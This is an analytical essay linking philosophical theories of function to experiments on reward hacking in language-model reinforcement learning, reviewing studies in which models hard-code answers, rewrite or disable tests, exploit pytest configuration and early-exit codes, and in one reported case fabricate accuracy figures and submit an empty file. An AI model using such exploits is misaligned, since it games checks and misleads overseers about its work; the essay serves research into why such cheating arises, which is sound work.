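The philosopher Fred Dretske described how learning can give a new function to something that already exists. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already enters a particular state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at some pellets while exploring, finds the red ones palatable, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. Learning has connected the state to pecking partly because the state correlates with the presence of red pellets. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the state as an indicator.

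The visual state need not have changed, and the bird could already peck. The connection between them and the reason for it are new. This makes recruitment a good model for a cheating disposition whose parts all came from earlier training. Pretraining might leave a language model with both an internal state that occurs when tests are visible in the prompt and the ability to special-case. If RL connects the two because special-casing is rewarded when tests are visible, the state gains the function of indicating visible tests, although RL created neither the state nor the ability.

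Suppose that before RL the model special-cases in 1% of its attempts, whether or not it can see the tests. If RL raises the rate to 60% when tests are visible and leaves it at 1% when they aren't, recruitment is a plausible explanation. If the rate rises to 60% in both conditions, the state has gained no new control over the behaviour, and reward has only made special-casing more common. The case is harder if the state was already connected to special-casing because the pretraining text usually contained hard-coded answers next to visible tests. RL might then only strengthen the connection, and Dretske's original idea doesn't clearly settle whether that is recruitment. Garson complains that Dretske never clearly defined the term or identified a mechanism, and proposes competition between neural structures. On that proposal, strengthening an old connection would be enough if it won out over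 rivals because of what the state indicates.

### Learning from examples and learning from effects

Butlin thinks that both supervised learning, in which a system learns from correct examples, and RL can create functions. Training preserves some features of a system and modifies others, and a preserved feature has the function of producing the effect that led training to preserve it. The feature can be a disposition or a combination of weights. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in denying that everything that persists because of its effects has a function. For example, a leak in a gas hose has no function, even if it persists because the fumes overcome everyone who comes to mend it. Learning is different because, like natural selection, it can produce complex systems that achieve results reliably.

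In Butlin's view, RL adds goals. In supervised learning, the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and the system's output doesn't affect the next input. For example, an image classifier that mistakes a panda for a bear receives the right label and then another image. In RL, the feedback is a reward and a new situation that the output helped to produce. A game-playing system can therefore learn a move that gains nothing immediately but leads to points later. Butlin says that such learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, and that only systems shaped by it have goals.

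Pretraining is like supervised learning in this respect, because the model's prediction of one word never changes the next word in the document. People's reasons for writing special-casing programs affect the model only through the text. Butlin discusses a similar case in which a supervised system learns to imitate an RL system perfectly. Butlin denies that the imitator is an agent, because its own learning did not depend on what its outputs achieved.

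Butlin holds that RL systems become agents by degrees, as reinforcement learning explains more of their outputs. If so, a disposition that begins in pretraining and later earns reward should also acquire a function gradually. If RL raises special-casing from 1% to 60%, and the rate would otherwise have stayed at 1%, about 59 of every 60 cheats depend on reward. If contaminated fine-tuning has already produced a 95% rate and RL raises it to 99%, the same calculation gives only about 4 in 99. This may underestimate the role of reward, because other updates might have weakened the habit without reward to maintain it.

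It is less clear that a simple coding task involves goals in Butlin's sense. Butlin excludes systems that only learn which of several slot machines pays best, because playing one machine doesn't change the situation the system faces next. If a whole program counts as one output, submitting it for a score seems similar to playing a slot machine. If each token counts as an output, it becomes part of the input for the next token, and GRPO gives it credit for a reward that arrives at the end. Butlin accepts a similar method, Monte Carlo control, as sufficient for agency. A model that finds a test file, overwrites it and then runs the tests is a clearer case of having goals, since each step changes the situation the model faces next. But even the slot-machine player has dispositions that reward has stabilised, so special-casing could have a function whether or not the model has goals.

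### Functions from training and functions from use

Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the argument to a model's internal states. In a 2026 restatement of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they say that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying that information helped the system persist or reproduce. They think fine-tuning for factual accuracy can meet the second condition. States that help a model produce true answers persist through this training because they carry information that matters to success.

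This argument suits behaviour the model already had, because it requires only that fine-tuning keep a state for the right reason. It also applies to cheating: if programs with hard-coded answers pass the tests, a state that carries the expected answers can persist because it helps the model write those programs. There is a separate dispute about what such a state would represent. But surviving fine-tuning doesn't show that the state was kept because it was useful, since the training may never have affected it. A better test would be to compare a training run in which the information helps to earn reward with one in which it doesn't. If the state survives equally well in both, its usefulness doesn't explain its survival.

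Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that theories of this kind gained their credibility from animals without language, which natural selection shaped for things like feeding and fleeing. Cojocariu argues that the theories lose their explanatory force when philosophers apply them to systems selected for linguistic adequacy. This objection is stronger against representations from pretraining than against functions from RL on code, where a test program runs the model's code and checks what it returns, so the standard of success isn't only linguistic. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves allow that the best theory for networks may differ substantially from theories developed for animals.

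*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes replacing functions from training with "deployment functions". A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function, even if nobody knows about the component. For example, ancient Roman concrete survives in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but on this proposal the minerals still had the function of forming them.

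Special-casing has no deployment function in a model that people use to write working software, because it contributes nothing to that use. It does have one if a company deploys the same model only to score well on a benchmark with known tests, so the function can appear or disappear without any change to the weights. Under the proposal, this focus on present use is an advantage, because researchers who study a model's internal workings usually want to predict its failures and improve its performance on current tasks. That is reasonable for many purposes, but a deployment function does not explain why special-casing is common, and predicting where it will appear may still require knowing which tests rewarded it.

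On a more traditional view, an artefact's function comes from its designers' intentions. Developers want a coding model to write correct programs, so on this view special-casing is a defect however much reward it earned. This is plausible for the model as a whole, but harder to apply to its parts. According to the same proposal, Hurshman argued in 2024 that components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. Developers who have never noticed special-casing can't have intended it to do anything, but they can still call it a defect, because that requires only an intention about the model's programs.

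Developers' intentions might also affect the habit's function through the training process. Millikan distinguishes direct functions from derived ones, which a thing has because something with its own function produced it as a means of performing that function. Conley uses this distinction to explain how synapses can have functions without reproducing. If the function of an RL run is to produce a model that writes working software, special-casing gets no derived function, because it isn't a means of doing that. It could get one if the run's function is to maximise the reward that the developers specified, since special-casing is an effective way to do so. Developers usually intend maximising reward as a way of producing a model that writes working software, but a cheat earns reward without producing working software.

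Garson offers the theory of retention to explain biological functions and allows that artefacts may get theirs differently. He accepts that different selection processes can give one trait conflicting functions. For example, the brain's reward system may have evolved to make us pursue food and sex, and may acquire through learning the function of making us pursue cocaine instead. Special-casing could likewise have the function of passing tests and still be a defect in the product.

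## Evidence on what earlier training supplies

If rewarding a model can give its habits functions, we need to know which habits it has when RL begins, and in particular whether it already has a disposition to cheat or only knows about exploits.

Before RL, experimenters can distinguish a model's knowledge of exploits from a disposition to cheat. They measure knowledge by asking the model about exploits. They measure the disposition by giving the model tasks on which it could cheat, without mentioning cheating, and counting how often it does. Many studies take only one of these measurements, or take them from a model that has already been through its developer's RL.

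### Stand-ins for pretraining

The cleanest experiment would be to pretrain two models, one with text about cheating and one without, and put both through the same RL. But pretraining is expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, even though the models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Most researchers instead take an existing model and train it further on text about cheating, often synthetic documents. Fine-tuning on examples of cheating is a looser substitute, because it trains the model to cheat on tasks.

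Both stand-ins exaggerate the influence that ordinary text would have. In a pretraining corpus, documents about fooling tests are scattered among hundreds of billions of words on other subjects. Experimenters often train a model on little but such documents for a while, late in its training.

Tice and colleagues varied what their models' training text said about AI systems, then asked the models thousands of questions in which an AI assistant had to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action. The model trained on unfiltered web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding documents in which AI systems misbehave, as about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, and adding documents in which they behave well lowered it to 9%. The well-behaved documents had most of their effect even when they appeared only in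 the last tenth of this training, which suggests that adding material late is a reasonable approximation of including it throughout.

So text can give a model a disposition as well as knowledge, and part of the effect survived later training on conversations and on preferred answers. But after that training, the model with extra documents about misbehaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the one with unfiltered text, which reversed the earlier difference. The experiment measured choices between two written options and included no coding tasks or RL. It makes a pretrained disposition to cheat more plausible but doesn't show one.

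### Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues ran the fullest experiment on contaminated examples. Their environment is based on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and another with the test that checks the answer. It returns both files and can alter either. The proxy reward depends on these returned files, whereas the true reward requires an answer that reaches the original target and uses each original number once. During RL, the model earned the proxy reward and a basic reward for correct formatting. The prompt doesn't suggest cheating, but it states that the model will earn reward only if the test passes.

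Khalifa and colleagues first ran RL directly on eight open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters each. Two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the game. Those six may well have encoded the fact that a test can be rewritten, but whatever tendency they had to do it was too weak for RL to elicit and amplify in that run.

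The experimenters then fine-tuned models on the o4-mini attempts described earlier, fewer than 200 of which were cheats, out of 15,599. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when RL began. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to cheat under RL alone, then reached cheating rates of 80–90% during training and more than 96% in the final evaluation.

A control run shows that the cheats in the fine-tuning data caused the cheating during RL. Khalifa and colleagues removed them, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the remaining data and repeated the RL. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model eventually solved about 78% of the problems honestly.

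A starting rate near zero is compatible with a real disposition. Each step of RL used eight attempts at each of 32 problems. If the model cheated in 1% of attempts, which would be hard to see on a graph, an average step would contain two or three cheats for RL to reinforce. Fine-tuning therefore probably left a faint disposition, and RL spread it from rarity. (The starting rate doesn't by itself determine when cheating takes over, as Deng and colleagues found in their own coding runs.)

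Even after the contaminated fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether such models had been trained on too few cheats, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. More cheats generally led to earlier cheating during RL. Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate ended at about 80% with all three sets. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while both reached roughly 45–52% with the other two sets.

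Llama-3.2-3B did not start cheating after training on a set of 15,599 examples that included nearly 200 cheats, but it did after training on a set of 2,000 that included 100. The proportion of cheats therefore seems to matter more than the number, at least for small models. This makes the result harder to extend to pretraining, where the proportion would be far lower.

Earlier training can evidently weaken a disposition to cheat as well as supply one. Under RL alone, Qwen2.5-3B cheated in about 60% of attempts, three times its rate after fine-tuning on examples that included 5% cheats. The other 95% were honest solutions, which may have taught the model to earn the reward properly or weakened a tendency to cheat that it already had.

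The contaminated examples were also associated with a different form of cheating. One problem gave the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through RL alone, couldn't reach 57, so it changed the target to 175, which it could reach as 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the contaminated examples, rewrote the test so that it always returned True. With sampling randomness turned off, every cheat by the smaller model changed the target, and every cheat by the larger one altered the test file.

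Khalifa and colleagues think the examples taught the larger model a particular way to cheat. This is plausible, since o4-mini had sometimes cheated by altering the test. But the two models differ in size as well as in training, so a fair comparison would put the same model through both procedures. If they are right, the model cheats by rewriting the test because of the fine-tuning examples, and it does so in nearly every attempt because of reward.

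### Documents that describe exploits

Fine-tuning a model on examples of cheating trains it to cheat, so it isn't surprising that it develops a disposition to cheat. Training on documents that only describe the exploits is a better test of whether knowing about them is enough to produce that disposition.

In one version of the experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tests. They then ran RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and afterwards also misbehaved in unrelated situations, which was the paper's main concern. Outside researchers can't measure what the documents had supplied before RL, because they don't have the model's weights or the full details of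 its training.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, therefore reproduced the experiment with open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developers publish every stage of its training, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The Olmo models had only been pretrained, while OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models. All four were then trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents, with no other text mixed in, followed by general instruction training.

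The documents described three exploits. A program can end the test process early with a code that signals success. It can return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeds. It can also change failures into passes by including `conftest.py`, a configuration file that the Python testing tool pytest loads automatically.

Golechha and colleagues tested models before RL and found that training on the documents had given them substantial knowledge of the exploits but at most a slight disposition to cheat. Asked general questions about reward hacking, the document-trained models mentioned the specific exploits in 25–30% of answers, compared with 0–7% for models not trained on the documents. On coding tasks with no hints, the document-trained models cheated extremely rarely, and the original models never did.

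The prompts in the RL that followed never mentioned the exploits. Both Olmo models still learned to cheat in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either of its runs, despite knowing about the exploits. When the RL prompt also described the exploits, all four models learned to cheat. Knowledge from documents was therefore enough for the Olmo models, but the GPT-OSS models needed a prompt that led them to try the exploits.

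Another measurement taken before RL would have predicted the opposite. When the prompt described the exploits, document training made the GPT-OSS models more likely to cheat but generally had no such effect on Olmo. How often a model uses an exploit described in its prompt is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will start using one by itself. The GPT-OSS models may also have solved more tasks honestly, which would have left fewer groups in which only cheating could earn reward.

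The first experiment in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* repeats this design with controls. Four base models (two from the Qwen2.5-Coder series, one Gemma and one Llama) were trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents describing the same three exploits. They then had instruction training, with conversations that mentioned the exploits removed, followed by 500 steps of RL on hard programming problems. The RL prompt did not mention cheating.

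The experimenters checked each program with two graders, only one of which the exploits could fool. They counted a program as a confirmed cheat if it contained one of the exploits, passed the grader that could be fooled and failed the other. Such cheats emerged in all four models, but the same documents led to different habits in different models. Gemma and Llama mostly ended the test early, and the larger Qwen model mostly used the configuration file. The smaller Qwen model also ended the test early, but it started later and did so less often than the others.

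For the larger Qwen model and Gemma, the experimenters also made versions with the documents but no RL, and with RL but no documents. Both kinds rarely passed even the grader that the exploits could fool, so they can't have cheated successfully often. Other models that used their passing programs as references almost never cheated either. The documents supplied something that RL needed, but the models barely acted on it until RL rewarded them.

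These exploits use standard features of Python and its testing tools, which both models had almost certainly seen in ordinary code and manuals during pretraining. Yet in the version without documents, RL alone seldom led to successful cheating. Material scattered through pretraining data may have to be more prominent, or tied more explicitly to fooling tests, before RL can make use of it.

The documents consistently described the exploits as misaligned behaviour, and the models learned to use them anyway. This supports the earlier point that a forum post warning against hard-coding may still teach a model how to do it. The two Qwen models also special-cased, which was not one of the three exploits the experimenters tracked. They may have picked this up from ordinary pretraining text, but we can't tell without knowing how often they did it before RL.

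### Documents that describe a tendency

Documents can also describe how AI systems behave. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training on such descriptions changes what a model does. They wrote two sets of synthetic documents about Anthropic's model Claude. In one set Claude always reward hacks when it can, and in the other it never does. Neither set contains a worked example of cheating.

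In the first evaluation, models did mildly leading office tasks, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone, and a second model judged whether their answers had gamed the request. The experimenters showed the tested models only examples of good behaviour. They also ran a coding test in which a program could overwrite the function that graded it. Before this test, the models were trained with RL that rewarded only the format of their answers.

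| Share of responses | No added documents | Documents for reward hacking | Documents against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed office tasks, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gamed office tasks, Haiku model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Tried to overwrite the coding test, Haiku model | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

These are changes in disposition, because nobody asked the models to cheat and no reward had favoured it. But the changes are small and less regular than they appear in the table. In one of the smaller models, the documents in favour of reward hacking had no such effect. The office tasks also measure milder behaviour than test tampering, such as exaggeration or pretentious language, and a harmless model could sometimes meet the criteria. Attempts to overwrite tests rose from 2 in 10,000 to 9, of which 3 succeeded.

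Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models more realistic training, either supervised training on conversations or RL for helpful, honest and harmless answers. All versions reduced test overwriting to zero or close to it. They also removed the rise in deceptive behaviour, except that one version of the RL left a slight increase in deceptive reasoning.

Subtler changes lasted longer. Models trained on the documents in favour of reward hacking still gamed the office tasks slightly more often, though some of the differences may be noise. The documents against it still lowered the rate after RL but not after supervised training on conversations. In several settings the documents also had a lasting effect on flattery, measured by how often a model adopted the user's political views, but no effect survived supervised training on Anthropic's production data. Hu and colleagues suggest that more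 survives RL because RL works on the model's own outputs, whereas supervised training uses text from other sources. Some of these tendencies may also have persisted because they rarely appeared in rollouts or made no difference to reward.

In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues first used supervised training to make reasoning about how to maximise reward rare in all the models. They then ran RL in a simple environment whose grader accepted both proper answers and answers that gamed the task. Gaming increased in every model, including those trained on none of the documents. But the models trained on documents about Claude's love of reward reasoned about reward much more often afterwards. The documents had a lasting effect that the earlier measurement missed, and it influenced how the models reasoned when RL rewarded gaming. This effect could be described as a hidden disposition, but it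 could also be a belief about Claude that became relevant again once gaming was rewarded.

*Shallow Beliefs* found a similar effect on the speed of learning. The experimenters trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 of the approving documents described earlier, then ran RL on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. Nearly every document-trained run was cheating after 10–15 steps, sooner and more reliably than runs without the documents. But the documents described the exploits as well as approving of them, so the effect could come from knowledge, approval or both. The RL prompt gave both groups hints about the exploits, which makes it less likely that knowledge explains the whole difference. We can't separate the two influences without also testing documents that describe the exploits but don't approve of them.

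### Models without added material

Researchers have to test unmodified models to learn what ordinary training has already done, because stand-ins show only what a certain kind of text can do.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to get models to learn to cheat through RL. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader and included clues from which a model could in principle work out each exploit. They tried many forms of RL on Qwen 3, mainly on the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between scores on the exploitable and secure graders grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that gap came from honest programs with bugs that the exploitable grader's weaker tests had missed.

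EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When prompted for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. This is the clearest separation of ability from disposition in these studies. But fine-tuning had supplied part of the disposition, so the result doesn't show what either model learned in pretraining.

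GPT-OSS also shows that a disposition can depend on the setting. It readily extended its cheating to new exploits here, and *It's Just a Small Weapon* found that gpt-oss-20b often hacked before that paper's RL began. But in the UK reproduction, it didn't learn to cheat without hints. A model's cheating rate therefore means little without a description of the tasks, the exploits and the prompt.

Khalifa and colleagues give one of the few counts of special-casing in models without added examples. On a set of simple Python problems, cheats made up about 3% of the programs by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, and about 4% of those by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These rates are similar to the 1% in the prime-counting example, although they are shares of only the programs that passed. The model that flagged the cheats agreed moderately to substantially with human judges, so it could have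 flagged some of these programs wrongly.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, chose two small models that had not been through RL with automatic checks of this kind and gave them permission to rewrite the tests. From the first step of RL, the models did so unprompted in a large share of attempts. This disposition seems to come from earlier training, but it may only have been the common habit of writing tests along with code, since most of the rewritten tests contained real checks, which the models' own solutions then failed. The habit need not have been a way of cheating at this stage, though it could become one once reward favoured it.

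In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied gridworlds instead of code. Gridworlds are small boards drawn in text characters, where a model moves one square at a time. Some boards have both an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. On one board, taking a shortcut lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score. Four large models played without training on the boards. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged about 28 on the observed reward and 13 on the hidden score.

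Çağatan and Zhao describe this as specification gaming without task-specific training, but it is weak evidence that pretraining supplied a disposition to cheat. The paper acknowledges that the models' developers had already trained them in ways that typically include RL on code and mathematics. The prompts also didn't explain the rewards, and the models tended to take the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they may just have been heading for the goal. On another board, which rewards a boat for driving over arrows on a track, one model's hidden score rose from about −9 to 22 when the prompt told it to complete laps, so some of the apparent gaming there was probably a failure to understand the task.

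Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with RL. These models showed no such gap between observed reward and hidden score before RL, but showed a clear one afterwards. On the boat track, for instance, the two larger models learned to move back and forth over one arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that RL produced the gap and that the models did not inherit it from earlier training.

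The comparison can't establish that, because all the models performed near the bottom of the scale before RL. A model that can hardly play has little chance to show whether it prefers shortcuts. The paper attributes the RL results partly to the models' strong initial tendency to head for the nearest reward, which points to something inherited from earlier training. Reward could easily turn that tendency into a disposition to cheat, though it wouldn't be one to begin with.

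### Disposition, knowledge or neither

The table shows what each result establishes about the model before the RL in question.

| Result | What it shows before RL |
|---|---|
| Countdown-Code, contaminated examples | Probably a faint disposition, which fine-tuning supplied |
| Hu and colleagues' documents | A small disposition, mostly to mild gaming |
| EleutherAI, fine-tuned GPT-OSS | A disposition, at least partly from fine-tuning |
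| EleutherAI, fine-tuned Qwen 3 | Knowledge and ability, with little disposition |
| UK reproduction | Knowledge, with at most a trace of disposition |
| Multi-agent study, documents without RL | Knowledge, with little successful cheating |
| Khalifa and colleagues' untreated models | Possibly a small disposition to special-case |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | Approval of cheating; can't separate disposition from knowledge |
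| Wu and Tang | Can't tell cheating from ordinary test-writing |
| Gridworlds | Can't tell, because of earlier RL or very poor play |

None of these experiments traces a disposition to cheat on tests to ordinary pretraining text. The untreated Qwen models provide the closest evidence, but they had also had other training, and nobody removed the relevant text to see whether the disposition disappeared. That experiment would also show whether the disposition is an exaptation or a preaptation.

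The results also cast doubt on "maintained by reinforcement learning" as a description of most of these cases. Where experimenters measured cheating before RL and saw it take over later, it was usually rare or nearly absent at the start. Reward made it common, rather than just removing occasional lapses from an established habit. It is easiest to say that special-casing acquired the function of passing tests when it spread in this way, and this may be true even on the strict definition of Brunet and colleagues.

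## Evidence on whether reinforcement learning reworks the cheating

RL can make a cheat more common without altering it, as when a three-line program that returns 4, 8 and 25 goes from 1% of attempts to 60%. It can also change how the cheat works or which tasks the model uses it on. This difference matters most on Gould and Vrba's view, because on that view only the parts of a cheat that reward has reworked can have the function of passing tests.

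### Cheating in 325 training runs

Deng and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode programming problems in 325 RL runs and recorded more than 19 million rollouts. In 305 of the runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would check the program but did not show it, so the model could write its own version and be rewarded for passing that. In the other 20, the prompt asked for minimal code that passed the visible examples, and the model could pass by special-casing them. In both setups, a program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the weaker check.

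Onset here means the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat. Models that cheated more before RL sometimes reached this point much later than models that had cheated less. Onset also varied between repeated runs with the same model and settings.

Drawing more rollouts per problem could bring the onset forward, as noted earlier, and the order of the problems also mattered. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this groups the hard problems late in the run, when few honest successes compete with the cheats. They used a simulator to choose four other orders, and in real runs the onset came 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orders. The starting model, and therefore the inherited disposition, was the same, but how soon that disposition became dominant depended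 on what it competed with for reward.

In the runs with visible examples, many programs that passed only the examples were faulty attempts at a real solution. Clear hard-coding was much rarer at first, but it eventually dominated. For a problem about colouring a grid, one program returned 3, 6 and 580986 for three particular grid sizes and 0 for every other size. Hard-coding probably succeeded because copying the listed answers works on almost any problem, whereas a faulty algorithm passes the examples only by luck. The trick seems to have been complete before it spread. A count of all programs that passed only the examples would not show the shift from faulty attempts to hard-coding, because it would include both.

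### What the simulator's terms mean

The simulator, called SimHack, keeps track of how likely a rollout on each problem is to be correct, to cheat or to do neither. In simplified form, it updates these probabilities after each batch by

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

where $S_t$ holds the current probabilities, $B_t$ is the batch of sampled outcomes, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The multiplicative term $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and the additive term $\beta$ contributes a change that doesn't depend on their present strength. It is tempting to read $\alpha$ as maintenance and $\beta$ as the creation of new behaviour.

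The full version of the simulator rules this reading out. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of how likely one outcome is relative to another. Each problem has fixed starting log-odds and an offset $\Delta_t$ that begins at zero. Without a smoothing term, the offset changes by

$$\Delta_{t+1} - \Delta_t = \eta_t\,(b_t + A_t\odot\Delta_t),$$

where $A_t$ and $b_t$ are the multiplicative and additive effects and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. At the first step the offset is zero, so the multiplicative term has nothing to act on. The whole change comes from the additive term, even if the model already cheats in half its attempts. Adding to log-odds also multiplies the odds. If we ignore honest successes, an addition of 1 takes a cheating rate of 1% to about 2.7%, and a rate of 10% to about 23%. The additive term therefore amplifies what is already there. Nothing in the simulator starts from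 zero anyway, because it replaces zero probabilities with small positive ones.

The additive term measures how much reinforcing a cheat on one problem raises cheating on others. Reinforcing cheats on the grid-colouring problem had the strongest effect. A model can therefore begin to cheat on problems where it previously did not, which is a change in the conditions under which it cheats. But SimHack can't represent a change in how the cheat works, because it puts all cheats in one category.

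The simulator also can't show whether reward is maintaining a habit. As in GRPO, a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the simulated update. If every group is like this, the habit stays at its current rate once the smoothing term has decayed. The simulator thus assumes that a habit persists when nothing acts on it, but in a real model other influences on the weights might erode it.

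SimHack nevertheless predicts onset well. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight untried training set-ups of the larger one. Its average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. Because SimHack's categories are fixed, its accuracy counts somewhat against the idea that the cheat must improve before it takes over, although the fitted terms could have absorbed the effects of gradual improvement.

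### How much the starting rate matters

An experiment with planted keywords seems to contradict the finding about starting rates. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers asked a model with about a billion parameters for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before RL | Steps until half contained it |
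|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer, but even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to spread, and that the starting rate matters less below about 1%. The second claim rests mainly on "copper" and "ocean". "Tuesday" doesn't fit it, because it started out half as common as "copper" and took more than twice as long. The three lowest starting rates are exactly what one, two and three stories out of 640 would give, so they may be quite imprecise.

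The two findings are compatible. The keyword experiment used the same task and model throughout and rewarded every occurrence of the word, so little except the starting rate could affect the speed. When Prime Intellect kept the word the same ("silver") and varied how the visible task was scored, the halfway point ranged from 38 to 77 steps and came soonest when the visible task was nearly impossible.

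Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied each trick's starting rate by its chance of success. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges, some of which accept a lone "{" as a correct answer. If a trick appears in 3% of 256 rollouts and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it receives about 4.6 rewards per step. A trick that appears in 1% and succeeds 90% of the time receives about 2.3. This product correctly identified the first trick to take hold in all 12 of the main runs where one did. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six of those runs, and the starting rate alone in two.

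The tricks in these runs were common enough to spread only because the experimenters had planted them through fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they appeared in 19 of 174,760 responses, and in runs without planted tricks none took hold within 300 steps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes two uncommon habits that the model had not exploited by the end of training. Even if a rare cheat would eventually spread with enough training, an actual run may end before it does.

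Lyu and colleagues saw a second trick overtake the first in several of their runs. Once most responses in a group use the first trick, its reward is close to the group's average, and only a trick that the judge accepts more often can gain on it. Both tricks were present from the start, and reward favoured first one and then the other, though from outside the model seems to have improved its cheating.

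### A cheat that failed and came back

Wu and Tang may have observed a real change in how a cheat works. For about the first ten steps, their two models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, often rewrote the tests with real checks that their own programs failed. Over the next 15 steps or so, the models largely stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success. Then rewriting returned, but the new tests checked nothing and printed a message such as "All tests passed." After training, Phi cheated in 99.9% of attempts and Llama in 78.9%. The same three phases appeared with five random seeds for each model.

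The models seem to have returned to cheating because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. When the problems were easier, Phi kept solving them and never went back to rewriting tests, whereas Llama, which solved fewer, did. The experimenters also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Lowering this limit from 50 to 10 made both models return to cheating sooner.

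Wu and Tang suggest that attempting honest work taught the models more about what would pass, which made a better cheat possible. They give no direct evidence for this, and selection among existing variants could also produce the three phases. If a few of the earliest rewritten tests already had no checks, they would have passed and begun to spread at once, but they would have been too rare to notice while the common kind was failing. The apparent return of the cheating would then be the rise of a separate variant.

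The published code shows that the change was small. The early test functions run their checks and then print that all tests passed, so deleting the checks produces something very like the later version. If the later version arose this way, reward turned ordinary test-writing into a cheat by removing the checks. That would be a modification for a new use, which Gould and Vrba could call an adaptation.

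### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

A larger comparison seems to show RL producing new kinds of cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs with tools, such as cleaning data and training a small predictor, where shortcuts were available. DeepSeek-V3 took an illegitimate shortcut in 0.6% of runs (95% CI 0.1–2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (95% CI 10.0–18.5%). Both models come from the same pretrained network, but V3 then had mainly supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight into RL. Across the four families of tasks, V3's rates ranged from 0.4% to 0.8% and R1-Zero's from 12.1% to 15.8%.

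V3's main exploit was reading answers from files left near the task, while R1-Zero more often skipped required steps or tampered with the evaluation. In one job, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that the script never loaded the trained predictor. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file in place of the predictor. But Thaman scored at most a few hundred runs per model, so V3's 0.6% is only one or two exploits, too few to show which kinds of cheating are most common for V3.

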